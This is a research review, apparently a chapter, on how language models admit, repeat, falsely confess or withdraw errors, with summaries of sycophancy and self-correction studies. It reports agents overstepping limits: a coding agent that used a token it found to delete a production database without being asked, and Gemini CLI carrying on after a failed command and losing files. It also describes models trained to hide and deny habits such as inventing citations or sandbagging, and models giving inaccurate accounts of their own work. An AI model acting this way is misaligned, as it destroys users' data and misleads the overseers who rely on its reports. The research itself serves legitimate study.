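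*Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models* found that GPT-4o added disclaimers to 96.9% of its answers about children's hip X-rays, whereas Sharma and colleagues found none in answers about mammograms from the November 2024 version. The hip study seems to have used a broader definition of disclaimers, with examples that include advice to have a medical team review the X-ray. Different prompts and images could also explain part of the gap, so percentages from different studies don't form a reliable trend.

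### How readers respond to caveats

Even a faithful caveat can do harm if readers treat it as a reason to reject the answer. Suppose a model marks 100 answers as 60% certain and is right about 60 of them. A reader who rejects all 100 avoids 40 errors but loses 60 correct answers. The caveats help most if the reader checks the marked answers, or at least weighs them against other evidence. Researchers have to measure reliance on right and wrong answers separately to find out whether the caveats help.

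In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) studied 308 people who answered factual questions with help from a model. Explanations made people rely more on the model's answers, whether right or wrong. People relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. Sources and contradictions both give the reader something specific to examine, though neither is a caveat.

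*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) tested displays of uncertainty at different levels of detail. Marks on individual words made people agree with the model more often but didn't make them better at finding its errors. A single mark for the whole answer made people less confident in their own final answers, as did an intermediate display that marked relations within the answer. People who saw the intermediate display also opened fewer links and searched the web less. The researchers suggest that they may have relied on the model's displayed uncertainty instead of checking for themselves. That would be a serious side effect for a safety signal, since a caveat is meant to prompt checking.

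A model's stated certainty can also affect how sure people feel. In an experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people rated their confidence in their decisions from 1 to 7. The average was about 5.9 when the AI's certainty was high and 5.6 when it was low. People were also slightly more confident when its advice was correct. These ratings show that people noticed the AI's certainty, but not whether they followed its wrong advice less often.

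Liu and colleagues cite earlier research in which expressions of uncertainty made people more cautious and more accurate when working with an AI. But more doubt doesn't always make people more cautious. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) cites a study in which a medium level of uncertainty increased people's trust.

The evidence on the effects of medical disclaimers is also mixed. *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* cites one study suggesting that disclaimers alone may barely affect what people think or do, and another in which people who heard a disclaimer were more likely to contact a health professional. In the paper's own experiment, models answered the most urgent questions almost entirely with explicit or urgent advice to seek care. That advice can help a patient even if the model has no doubt about its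 answer.

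## Admitting an error and then repeating it

A model may admit an error after giving an answer, sometimes because a user has pointed it out. The admission is useful only if the model then stops making the error, but models often repeat it.

### False claims in support of a wrong answer

When asked in 2023 whether 9677 is prime, GPT-4 answered "No" and claimed that 13 × 745 = 9677. The product is 9685, and 9677 is prime. In a separate session, GPT-4 correctly answered that 13 is not a factor of 9677. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) uses the term "snowballing" for cases where a model gives a wrong answer, then supports it with further false claims that it can identify as false when asked about them separately.

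The researchers wrote three sets of 500 yes/no questions, designed so that a wrong answer would need a specific false claim to support it:

- Is this number prime? (It always was, so a wrong answer needed a false factor.)
- Did any US senator represent this state and attend this college? (None had, so a wrong answer needed a false example.)
- Given a list of 12 flights, is there a route between these two cities? (There never was, so a wrong answer needed a nonexistent flight.)

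ChatGPT answered 60% of the questions wrongly on average, and GPT-4 83%. The researchers then extracted the supporting claim from each wrong answer and asked the same model about it in a new session. ChatGPT identified 67% of its false claims and GPT-4 87%. The rates varied a lot by subject. ChatGPT recognised 97% of its errors about flights but only 37% of the false factors it had given.

Both models usually began with "Yes" or "No", before showing any working. Zhang and colleagues argue that a model can't do a calculation with many steps while it produces a single token, so this first word is partly a guess. The model then tends to write an explanation that fits that answer.

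The recognition rates may be too high. In the prime-number test, the right answer to every follow-up question was "no", because a prime number has no such factors. A model that leaned towards "no" would have given many wrong first answers ("No, it isn't prime") and then seemed to recognise its mistakes. The researchers report no comparison with true factors. This is less of a problem for the questions about senators, because the model also had to confirm true facts. In one published example, GPT-4 correctly confirmed a senator's state and correctly denied that he had attended the college.

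Adding "Let's think step by step" to the question made the models reason before answering, and average error rates fell to 9% for ChatGPT and 4% for GPT-4. But of the 58 answers GPT-4 still got wrong, 55 contained false claims that it could recognise as false when checking them separately. Reasoning first mostly prevented wrong answers and did little to make the model retract them.

### Snowballing in later models

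Many current models reason before they answer, so they are less likely to guess at the first word. In long answers, one error can still lead to more, because the model builds each new claim on text that may already contain an error. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, measured this in factual answers by open Qwen3 models. An unsupported claim was 1.08 times as likely after another unsupported claim as after a supported one in the smallest model (0.6 billion parameters), and 1.71 times as likely in a model with 8 billion parameters.

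The figures don't really support Chakrabarti's conclusion that bigger models are less reliable. The chance of an unsupported claim after a supported one fell from 74% to 29% as the models grew. Multiplying these rates by the ratios above gives a fall from about 80% to 50% after an unsupported claim. The larger model therefore invented less in both cases, and the ratio rose only because the rate fell less after an unsupported claim. Neighbouring claims may also concern the same difficult subject. Chakrabarti tried to allow for this by using only answers with both kinds of claim, but difficulty can still vary within an answer.

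Chakrabarti found that the models' uncertainty about the next token rose sharply at the start of an invented claim, then halved within one token. Chakrabarti also tested semantic entropy, a detector that samples several answers and measures how much their meanings differ. Its scores were about 30% lower for inventions that directly followed another invention than for those that started a run. A detector that relies on the model's own uncertainty is therefore more likely to catch the first invention than the ones that follow it.

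Longer reasoning didn't reduce hallucinations in the simulated grid worlds of *HalluWorld* (2026), where GPT-5.5 hallucinated about 5% of the time at every level of reasoning, including none. The rate for Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 7.2% without reasoning and 8.1% at the highest level. These rates cover all hallucinations, so they don't show how many errors came from earlier ones.

### Reflecting on an error without removing it

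Reasoning models often stop to reconsider ("but wait") before they answer. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models*, examined the effect of this in DeepSeek-R1. They asked about RFCs, the public documents that define how the internet works, because anyone can check the answers against them.

To collect errors, the researchers asked the model plain factual questions, such as when a document was published, and kept the 439 that it got wrong in at least four of five attempts. They also planted three false facts in each of a set of "why" questions. One question was why devices must validate a simple checksum to prevent the forgery of a cryptographic code, although the code doesn't depend on the checksum. The model noticed more than once that the premise made little sense, but still ended up defending it.

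DeepSeek-R1 corrected all three planted errors in all five attempts for only 92 of 863 questions (11%), though this is a demanding standard. Even on the 484 questions that Lu and colleagues classed as hallucinations, the model adopted only 26% of the planted errors and corrected or rejected the rest. In some cases, it recognised a planted error but then invented new facts to support the question's premise.

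To trace the errors, the researchers split the reasoning into separate claims. GPT-4o-mini, under human supervision, labelled the false claims and recorded whether the model later accepted, corrected or rejected them. It also counted how often the model reconsidered something. On the plain factual questions, this happened an average of 9.3 times in wrong reasoning, compared with 4.4 in a control group of correct answers. Wrong reasoning also contained more hedging words such as "perhaps", with 37 compared with 17.

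Lu and colleagues conclude that reflection amplifies hallucinations, but their comparison can't show that. The controls were open "why" questions, whereas the wrong answers came from questions about dates and document numbers. A fact that is hard to recall could cause both the hedging and the error. The wrong reasoning was also 37% longer, which accounts for part of the difference.

In one case, the model was asked which document RFC 3866 had replaced. It recalled a title about email headers, but the real document concerns language tags in online directories. The model wrote "let me check" and described an invented search result that confirmed the wrong title. It finally answered that RFC 3866 had replaced nothing, which was also wrong. It expressed doubt repeatedly but could check its answers only against its own false memory.

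The team also tested whether corrections would help. They took 40 wrong chains of reasoning and used OpenAI's o3 to find the first false statement in each. Before, at or after that point, they inserted a correction worded like the model's own thoughts ("Hmm...") and deleted everything that followed. A model continued from there, and human reviewers judged the result. The model accepted 72% of the corrections but reversed the hallucination in only 22.5% of cases. Earlier corrections had more effect than later ones. In one case, the model accepted the correction and dropped a false claim, but its answer was still wrong because other errors remained.

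The continuations came from a 14-billion-parameter model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. This smaller model may have lacked facts that the full model knew. The experiment shows that a model can accept a correction and still answer wrongly, but it doesn't show how often DeepSeek-R1 itself would have reached the correct answer.

### An investment conversation in five steps

Jadad (2026), in *AI Knows What's Wrong But Cannot Fix It*, describes what happened when a person kept correcting a model. Between December 2025 and February 2026, Jadad, a physician and health researcher, used Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, DeepSeek, Perplexity and Llama through their ordinary interfaces. The three scenarios were diagnosing a child's skin condition, assessing an investment of several million dollars, and drafting Jadad's own answers for a public interview.

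Each session opened with a warning about habits to avoid, including inventing details, pushing the analysis back onto the user, and "solution drift" (developing plans before establishing the facts they depend on). Whenever the model showed one of these habits, Jadad named it and asked the model to stop. Jadad calls the resulting pattern "helicoid dynamics", after a spiral surface, and counted it as present when five steps occurred in order.

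| Step | What happened in the investment session |
|---|---|
| Failure | The model designed an organisation, a sales strategy and partnerships before anyone had shown that customers would buy |
| Correction by the user | Jadad called this solution drift and asked for evidence of demand first |
| Accurate admission | The model agreed that it had elaborated solutions without checking for demand |
| Proposed remedy | It described suitable ways to test demand, such as finding out who controlled the budgets |
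| Recurrence | In the same reply, it returned to the structures and partnerships that would follow if demand existed |

When Jadad pointed out that the model had repeated the error, it admitted that it kept "circling back to frameworks". It promised to discuss only demand, then wrote an investor pitch that praised its own disciplined approach and included a market-entry strategy.

Jadad reports the same pattern in all seven systems. The skin diagnosis went through six rounds of correction over more than two hours, and the interview went through ten. The interview is the closest of the three cases to hallucination as defined here, because the model invented parts of Jadad's life when it could have searched earlier conversations, admitted doing so, and then invented more. The problem in the investment session was mainly poor planning.

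This is evidence that the sequence can occur in recent systems, but it is a poor guide to how often it does. Jadad chose the scenarios, took part in every conversation and doesn't report having anyone else code the results independently. The study had no control group, such as sessions without corrections or with a different user. Jadad states that high-stakes wording made the failures worse than in otherwise identical low-stakes versions, but gives no figures.

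The transcripts don't settle the matter either. The appendix doesn't identify the systems and presents only one session for each scenario, in excerpts labelled "synthetic reconstructions" with the key statements quoted verbatim. Readers can't tell how many sessions there were or whether a model ever accepted a correction and simply continued the task. There seems to be no independent replication.

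Recurrence "at higher abstraction" is also open to interpretation. In the skin diagnosis, the model eventually used the patient's response to an antifungal cream correctly, then raised questions about missing details of the treatment. Jadad counted this as a recurrence, but another doctor might have found the questions reasonable.

When Jadad asked the models why they kept repeating the error, they often attributed it to their training. Such answers are weak evidence of the real cause because a model can write a plausible explanation without access to it. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), a study of six frontier models, found that a model's explanation of its error can conflict with its accuracy and confidence in other sessions.

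In a later session, in March 2026, the model partly broke the pattern. It first guessed diagnoses without asking for the patient's background. On a second attempt it asked about family history first, and it later suggested ending the conversation when the work was done. Jadad thinks the demands of the problem displaced the bad habit. A simpler explanation is that Jadad had just told the model to begin with family history and had said that stopping was a valid choice. Matter's coding agents also behaved much better with specific instructions and a clear way to stop.

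Jadad limits the claim to high-stakes decisions that are hard to reverse and can't be verified before someone has to commit, and accepts that reflection helps with mathematics, coding and other work that can be checked. Jadad also acknowledges that a case series can only generate hypotheses, yet argues that further training or better prompts can't make models reliable for these decisions, which is a much stronger conclusion than the evidence allows.

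### When a second attempt helps

Models can correct some errors without outside help. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, had five models answer questions and then review their own answers. The biggest gains came on SAT problems, where the review removed about 66% of the errors. In these problems, the model has to make each variable true or false so that every condition in a list holds. A solution is hard to find but easy to check.

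Claude Haiku 4.5's results depend heavily on the task. Each figure is a share of all questions in that test.

| Task | Changed from wrong to right | Changed from right to wrong | Accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAT problems | 17.9% | 0% | 75.6% → 93.6% |
| Reasoning, open answers | 9.9% | 6.8% | 28.8% → 31.9% |
| Reasoning, multiple choice | 12.8% | 13.3% | 35.0% → 34.5% |
| Expert knowledge, multiple choice | 11.0% | 8.5% | 11.0% → 13.5% |

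On the SAT problems, Claude never changed a right answer to a wrong one, so a changed answer was good evidence that the first had been wrong. On the multiple-choice reasoning questions, it changed slightly more right answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones, so a program that treated every changed answer there as an admission of error would often have been wrong.

Stav and colleagues also found that the gains tended to be larger for types of reasoning question whose answers two other language models had rated as easier to verify (a correlation of 0.65). In Codenames, a word game with no single right move, Claude replaced its first clue in about 99% of turns and its score fell. The models were not also asked to solve each problem again without seeing their first answer, so some of the gains may have come from the extra attempt.

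A model may also fail to correct an error it has the knowledge to fix. To test this, Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, put the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own reply. For example, a model that saw a user write that 1 + 1 = 3 corrected it, but when the same statement appeared as its own words, it stopped there. Tsui calls this difference the blind spot:

$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{\text{share corrected when the error is the model's own}}{\text{share corrected when the error is the user's}}$$

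The blind spot is the percentage by which a model's correction rate falls when an error is in its own reply instead of the user's message. It averaged 64.5% across 14 open models that don't reason before answering. At that average, a model that corrected 80% of users' errors would correct only about 28% of the same errors in its own replies. Claude Sonnet 4's blind spot was 41.4%.

Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by an average of 89.3%. Tsui attributes the blind spot largely to training, because ordinary fine-tuning examples almost never show a writer making a mistake and correcting it. Training on 5,306 examples of corrections reduced the blind spot by 76%.

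"Wait" is unlikely to work as well in normal use. Models in Tsui's tests caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of the errors they had made naturally, even when the errors appeared to be someone else's. They may have lacked the knowledge they needed to catch the rest. More capable models may also make fewer errors that are easy to fix. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* cites research in which weaker models corrected their own errors at a higher rate than stronger ones. Tsui's main test starts from wrong answers, so its figures don't show how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a correct one.

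### What outside feedback adds

Research cited in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) points out that finding a mistake is a different skill from fixing one that has already been found. With outside feedback, such as a failed test, a model may not have to find the mistake itself.

Without such feedback, a model may keep correcting things that don't need it. In *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It* (2026), models repeatedly reviewed and repaired the same code until they found no more bugs, and some repeatedly fixed bugs that didn't exist. The researchers also found an internal pattern that became active when a model detected a bug, whether or not the bug was real, so neither this pattern nor the model's words were enough to show that the code was wrong.

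*The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) tested outside checks on a four-stage chain in which agents turned figures into a narrative and then into an approved conclusion. GPT-4o's ability to detect the hallucinations fell by 21.1 percentage points along the chain. When the researchers placed checks between the stages, the share of hallucinations that survived was 42.2 points lower than when they used the same tools only at the end. The check after the first stage caught 75.4% of the hallucinations, because they were still plain numbers that a program could compare with reference values. The result doesn't show that the agents would have recognised the errors without these checks.

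Jadad's models also received outside feedback, since a person told them directly that they were wrong. But the feedback was a judgement about their reasoning, and only Jadad could judge whether the next reply complied. When code fails a test, by contrast, a program can rerun the test and block further steps until the code passes. The BlackSwan procedure similarly held back an agent's action while it looked for evidence against that action.

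Taken together, the experiments suggest that a correction is most likely to last under these conditions:

- The model knows the right answer, or the feedback supplies it.
- There is something definite to compare the new answer with, such as a list of constraints, a reference value or a sound test.
- The correction arrives before the model has built further claims on the error.
- A program or person checks the new answer, and doesn't accept the admission as proof that the model has fixed the problem.

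These conditions come from comparing different models and tasks, so it isn't clear how much each one matters. Jadad's investment scenario would be a good test. Researchers could give half the sessions a program that rejects any reply containing a business plan until the user has supplied evidence of demand, and give the other half only spoken corrections. If the model stopped drifting in the first group, the drift would be due more to a lack of enforcement than to an inability to change course.

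## Admitting errors that were not made

In Jadad's sessions, the models' admissions were mostly accurate, even though the errors came back. But models also admit to things they haven't done, withdraw correct answers when a user questions them, and dispute facts newer than their training text. These false alarms make real admissions harder to interpret.

### Confessing to invented citations

In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) evaluated lie detectors for language models. In part of this work, they trained models to have a hidden habit, such as inventing academic citations in answers about AI safety, and to deny it when asked. They wrote 40 questions about each of four habits, such as whether the model deliberately fabricates citations, and put them to both the trained models and ordinary models without this training.

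Llama 3.3 70B admitted to inventing citations on 8 of the 40 questions. Qwen3.5 27B and Qwen3.6 27B each did so on 1.

Language models invent citations, so even an ordinary model's "yes" could be loosely true. But Llama admitted to the other three habits about as often: dodging requests that might increase animal suffering (8 of 40), giving Anthropic researchers uncritical praise (8) and promoting itself over rival models (7). It's hard to see how inventing citations could explain those answers.

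Based on 40 questions, Llama's underlying rate of admitting to invented citations could be from about 10% to 35%, and the rate for each Qwen model could be as high as 13%. The uncertainty is probably larger because all 40 questions concern the same habit. The difference between Llama and the Qwen models is clearer across all four habits. In 160 questions, Llama made 31 admissions, Qwen3.5 made 1 and Qwen3.6 made 4. Llama is an older and less capable model, so its rate is a poor guide to the rates of current models.

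Llama's answers also depended on small changes in wording. In a set of 22 yes/no questions, it said that it had a "hidden objective" but not a "secret objective". (The paper counts four false admissions in this set but lists five.) The researchers put the same questions to a version of Llama that had been trained to pursue a hidden objective. For 11 of the questions with published answers, the truthful answer was "yes" for the trained version and "no" for the ordinary Llama. The trained version said yes to 3 of them, and the ordinary Llama said yes to 4. An auditor who relied on these admissions would have suspected the wrong model, though the trained version may have learned to conceal its objective.

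A third set of questions was about sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on tests. Llama 3.3 70B falsely admitted to it on 3 of 11 questions, and the smaller Llama 3.1 8B on 6. Gemma 3 27B and two gpt-oss models made no false admissions.

### Withdrawing correct answers

Suppose a model withdraws 40% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones when a user asks, "Are you sure?" A withdrawal then gives no information about whether the first answer was wrong. An overall rate of changed answers can't show this because it combines right and wrong answers. For example, *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Gupta, Jindal and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 experiment in which such challenges changed 46% of all answers, averaged over ten models.

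Saadat and Nemzer (2026), in *Certainty robustness*, gave four models 200 mathematics and reasoning questions, then followed each answer with either "Are you sure?" or "You are wrong!" in separate conversations. Neither reply gave the model any new information about the problem.

| Model | Right answers lost after "Are you sure?" | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers lost after "You are wrong!" | Wrong answers fixed |
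|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 54% (72 of 133) | 9% (6 of 67) | 23% (30) | 16% (11) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7% (9 of 131) | 14% (10 of 69) | 71% (93) | 16% (11) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% (2 of 169) | 23% (7 of 31) | 8% (14) | 35% (11) |
| Llama 4 Scout | 8% (6 of 73) | 9% (12 of 127) | 19% (14) | 14% (18) |

GPT-5.2 lost half its right answers when a user asked whether it was sure, but less than a quarter when the user said it was wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost more right answers when told it was wrong than when asked whether it was sure. Gemini 3 Pro was the only one of the four models that fixed wrong answers at a much higher rate than it lost right ones under both challenges.

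The table understates how often models withdrew wrong answers, because it leaves out cases where a model replaced one wrong answer with another. The experiment also had no comparison in which the model answered again without a challenge, so some changes may be ordinary variation between attempts.

The 54% figure for GPT-5.2 may also be specific to these questions. *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026) tested the same challenge on 20 correct answers per model, and GPT-5.2 dropped four of them (20%). The more compliant models in that test dropped none.

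Smaller models can be just as unstable. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) tested one model from the Qwen family and one from the Llama family under various kinds of pushback. The models changed 42% and 43% of their right answers to wrong ones, but corrected only 12.5% and 14% of their initially wrong answers.

Whether a challenge improves accuracy overall depends on how often the model was right to begin with. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, expresses this as a break-even rule. If *a* is the share of first answers that are right, *c* the share of wrong answers the model fixes and *k* the share of right answers it loses, a challenge helps when:

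$$a < \frac{c}{c+k}$$

In Saadat and Nemzer's figures, the break-even point for Gemini 3 Pro is about 95% after "Are you sure?" and 81% after "You are wrong!" Its first answers were right 84.5% of the time, which is between those two points, so the question raised its accuracy and the contradiction lowered it. For GPT-5.2, the break-even point after "Are you sure?" was only about 14%. By the same rule, a challenge can do more harm to a more accurate model, because more of its first answers are right.

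### Short replies and empty apologies

Lee's own experiments suggest that some tests make models look worse by cutting their replies short. Lee gave small open models multiple-choice questions, then wrote, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" When Qwen3 4B had at most 96 tokens to reply, it lost 8.4% of its right answers and corrected 12.3% of its wrong ones. With up to 1,024 tokens, it lost 13.6% of its right answers but corrected 43.2% of its wrong ones, and its overall accuracy rose by 5.7 percentage points.

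Qwen3 4B fixed wrong answers three times as often as it lost right ones. Random switching wouldn't produce that pattern. With four options, a model that switched at random would turn a wrong answer into a right one only a third of the time, but would lose a right answer every time. Qwen3 4B must therefore have worked out some of the answers the second time.

Apologies were a poor predictor of whether the model would change its answer. OLMo-2 7B began 80% of its longer replies with a concession such as "You're right" or "I apologize", but it abandoned only about 20% of its correct answers and fixed 34% of its wrong ones. Often it apologised and then repeated the same correct answer. A program that detected errors by searching for apologies would therefore count many that the model hadn't made.

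In the one case Lee tried, Qwen3 4B with short replies, telling the model not to change an answer without a reason had no measurable effect.

### Different challenges move different models

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with a user at the expense of accuracy. Models that yield to one kind of challenge often resist another, although the term suggests a single trait. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) tested eleven closed models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra. It replayed each conversation with and without the user's objection to subtract the changes that would have happened anyway.

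The main set contained 240 short moral scenarios. GPT-5-mini changed its verdict 38 percentage points more often when the user stated the opposite opinion, but only 5 points more often after "I don't think your answer is right." Across ten models, rankings based on opposing opinions were almost unrelated to rankings based on objections that offered no alternative.

The strongest recent models changed little on these scenarios. Opposing opinions had almost no effect on Opus 5, and GPT-6 Astra changed its original verdict only twice in 24,000 replays, both times after "Are you sure?" That is a large improvement on what Saadat and Nemzer saw in models released less than a year earlier. But the scenarios have no agreed right answers, so the results show only that the models are steady, which a model can also be when it is wrong.

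Naming an alternative answer also affects how models reply to factual questions. Gupta and colleagues added "I think the answer is" and a specific option to the user's objection, without giving a reason for preferring that option. This raised the share of replies that matched it by 14 to 49 percentage points, depending on the model and the task.

Challenges may not help models correct themselves as much as some have claimed. *PARROT* (2025) describes an earlier benchmark, SycEval, in which models changed to the right answer more often than they changed away from it. But when the user in such a test objects to a wrong answer by naming the right one, a model can correct its answer just by agreeing.

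### Doubting anything newer than the training data

In November 2025, Andrej Karpathy tried Gemini 3 a day before its release, and it insisted that the year was still 2024. According to Storyboard18's *Google’s Gemini 3 fell into ‘temporal shock’*, the model's initial training data included nothing after 2024. When Karpathy showed it news articles, images and screenshots of search results, it accused him of trying to trick it.

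The dispute ended when Karpathy turned on Google Search, which he had earlier forgotten to do, as BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued* explains. The model then confirmed the date and the headlines he had shown it, and wrote, "My internal clock was wrong."

Gemini had some reason for doubt, because a user can fake a screenshot and a model without a clock or an internet connection can't check one. Its mistake was to treat the absence of 2025 from its training data as evidence that 2025 hadn't arrived.

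*Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* reports similar doubt in Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning, though the model did not openly dispute the material. The author had asked it to edit a newsletter about recent events in AI. A summary of its reasoning described the material as a "purely fictional scenario" set in 2025, but the model edited it anyway. A user who didn't open the summary might never have known that the model had treated the news as fiction.

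Experiments on open models help explain why models get the date wrong. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) measured a model's "current year" by asking for it directly and by having the model complete phrases such as "In 2022 there" to find the year at which it switched from "was" to "is" or "will". After the models had been trained to follow instructions, both methods gave a year within about a year of the end of their training data. A model still in use more than about a year after its training data ends will therefore assume too early a date unless it is told otherwise.

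Putting a date in the prompt only partly fixes this. In 94.6% of attempts, it changed the year that models stated, but it changed the year implied by their verb tenses in only 1.7%. A model might therefore repeat the correct date and still treat recent events as if they hadn't happened yet. The researchers didn't test whether this happens in ordinary conversations, and their models were much smaller than Gemini 3.

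New software releases raise the same problem. Suppose a model's training text ends in January and a user asks for a library version released in March. Neither that version nor an invented one with a similar number appears in the training text. The model can truthfully write, "I have no record of this version," but it doesn't have enough evidence to write, "this version doesn't exist." A registry lookup can settle the question, as the search tool did for Gemini.

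Dasu and colleagues found that models wrongly refused very few of the solvable coding requests, but a fair test of this kind of doubt would need packages released after each model's training data ends.

### Pressure, unfamiliarity and evidence

Models may be responding to pressure from the user or to unfamiliar content rather than to evidence that they are wrong, which would explain all these false alarms. Saadat and Nemzer attribute the effect of pressure to training on human ratings. If raters prefer a model that apologises to one that insists, the model may learn to treat any challenge as a sign that the user knows better.

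Some results fit this account well. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) used questions that models answered correctly even after the options were swapped, which made lucky guesses unlikely. Pushback without any content still made Llama 3.1 8B abandon 38.6% of these answers, compared with 10.7% for a Mistral model and 0.8% for Gemma 2 9B. Lee found that Qwen3 4B abandoned 11.3% of even the correct answers to which it had given a probability of at least 90%.

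*Epistemic Regret Minimization* tested the content of a criticism separately from the pressure it puts on a model. After a critique of their reasoning, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-5.2 dropped correct answers only when the prompt also told them that they had "evaluated incorrectly". The sample was small, but it suggests that the accusation, rather than the critique, caused the models to drop correct answers.

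A user's agreement can have the opposite effect, making a model less likely to correct a wrong answer. Huang and Zhang planted wrong answers to arithmetic problems in the conversation as if the model had given them. When the user asked for the answer again without commenting on it, Claude Sonnet 4.6 corrected 11% of these errors and Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected 41%. When the user endorsed the wrong answer, the rate fell to about zero for both.

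But pressure alone doesn't predict how much a model will change its answer. In Huang and Zhang's moral scenarios, insults such as "You are so stupid" had much less effect on average than a polite opposing opinion. Haiku changed its verdict 36 percentage points more often when the user leaned hesitantly towards the opposite view, but only 11 points more often when the user was certain of it. Gemini 3 kept rejecting Karpathy's challenges even though he was right, so unfamiliarity explains that case better than deference does.

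*Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) found that models backed down more often when their first answer had been wrong. This may be because they were less confident in those answers, not because they discovered a mistake, but backing down is still some evidence that the first answer was wrong.

Huang and Zhang's arithmetic problems offer a clearer test because each has only two possible answers, so any change from a wrong answer is a correction. A model updates two counters over several rounds, then reports whether one of them ends above or below a threshold. The researchers chose problems on which each model tended to waver.

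Sonnet 4.6 usually redid the calculation when challenged. After "I don't think your answer is right," it gave up wrong answers more often than right ones, by 65 percentage points once the researchers subtracted changes that happened without a challenge. The share of its replies that showed new calculations rose from 15% to at least 70% under most of the polite challenges, and 85% to 94% of those replies ended with the right answer.

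Haiku 4.5, by contrast, gave up right and wrong answers at about the same rate after the same objection. When the user stated the opposite answer with fair confidence, it gave up right answers about 17 points more often. In one case, Haiku correctly said that the counter would be below 93.5 after 54 rounds (the true value was 87). When the user disagreed, it wrote that it would "recalculate more carefully", showed almost no working and gave a new value of 94.

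In a further test, Sonnet's earlier answers contained planted calculations, all complete, some correct and some with an error in one round that carried through to the result. After "Are you sure?", Sonnet corrected 38% of the faulty calculations and abandoned 4% of the sound ones. After the stronger objection, it corrected 57% and abandoned 6%. Here Sonnet did correct real mistakes after a challenge that contained no information, though it left many uncorrected. In a sample of the replies to faulty calculations, Sonnet identified the altered round or its true value in 39%, and all of those replies reached the right answer.

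Lee looked for the same distinction inside small models. Lee trained a classifier on the models' internal activity to predict which wrong answers they would correct, then used it to predict which right answers they would abandon. When replies were short, the classifier improved on predictions based on confidence alone, which suggests that a single tendency to switch answers might explain both changes. When the models had room to work in longer replies, the classifier added nothing, and they no longer seemed to correct errors and abandon right answers for the same reason.

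The proposed cause therefore fits Haiku 4.5 and models with little room to reply much better than it fits Sonnet 4.6. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) distinguishes yielding to pushback that contains no new information from correcting an error after receiving evidence. Sonnet's recalculations fall between the two, because the user supplied no evidence but the model produced its own.

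New working in a reply is a better sign of a real correction than an apology or a promise to recalculate, but a user still has to check that the working covers every step. When models redid the arithmetic from the beginning, the rounds they wrote out were correct in more than 98% of replies. Most wrong values appeared when the model skipped the remaining rounds and stated a result.

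## Agents that recognised the error after the damage

When a model wrongly withdraws an answer in conversation, the user can ask again. But a coding agent may act on a hallucination, such as "this folder exists" or "this deletion affects only the test system", before anyone questions it. Even if the agent later admits the error quite accurately, the files may already be gone.

### A production database deleted in nine seconds

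PocketOS makes software that car-rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On Friday 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live production database, which customers depended on.

The company's founder, Jer Crane, published an account the next day, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Crane wrote that the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, which developers use for testing, when it ran into a credential mismatch. He said it deleted a volume, a unit of storage at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway, to fix the mismatch, although nobody had asked it to delete anything.

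To do that, the agent needed an access token. It found one in an unrelated file and sent Railway a single deletion command. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and didn't know it could also delete storage. Railway didn't ask for confirmation, and the whole thing took nine seconds. Railway kept the volume's backups on the volume itself, so they were deleted too. The newest backup PocketOS could restore was three months old.

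Crane then asked the agent why it had done this. It replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, hadn't checked whether other environments used the same volume, and hadn't read Railway's documentation. In Crane's account, the agent showed no sign of recognising the error until he asked. He quotes nothing the agent wrote before the deletion, so we can't tell from his account whether it had any doubt at the time.

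The agent could easily have checked which environments used the volume. It already had the volume's ID, which the deletion command required, and could have compared it with the ID of production's storage. That would have exposed the error whether the two environments shared a volume or the agent had picked the wrong one, which is unclear from Crane's account. Having to search for a token was also a reason to stop and ask Crane, because it suggested that the task didn't require that kind of access.

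That Saturday, people arrived to collect rental cars from companies that no longer had their bookings. Crane spent the day helping customers reconstruct the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. He later confirmed the data had been recovered, according to Financial Express' *‘AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing’*.

### Files moved to a folder that may never have existed

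In July 2025, Anuraag Gupta was trying out Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent for the command line. Slashdot describes him as a product lead at the cybersecurity firm Cyware who was experimenting with AI coding and is not a developer. He asked the agent to rename the folder it was working in and move the files to a new folder. WinBuzzer's *Google’s Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses “Catastrophic” Failure* (2025) gives this sequence, based on his account:

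1. The agent noted that it couldn't rename a folder while working inside it. It proposed creating a new folder and moving the files there.
2. It ran the command to create the folder. The command failed, but the agent carried on as if it had worked.
3. It ran the commands to move the files.
4. Gupta couldn't find the new folder and asked the agent to reverse what it had done.
5. The agent tried to recover the files, failed, and admitted that it had lost them.

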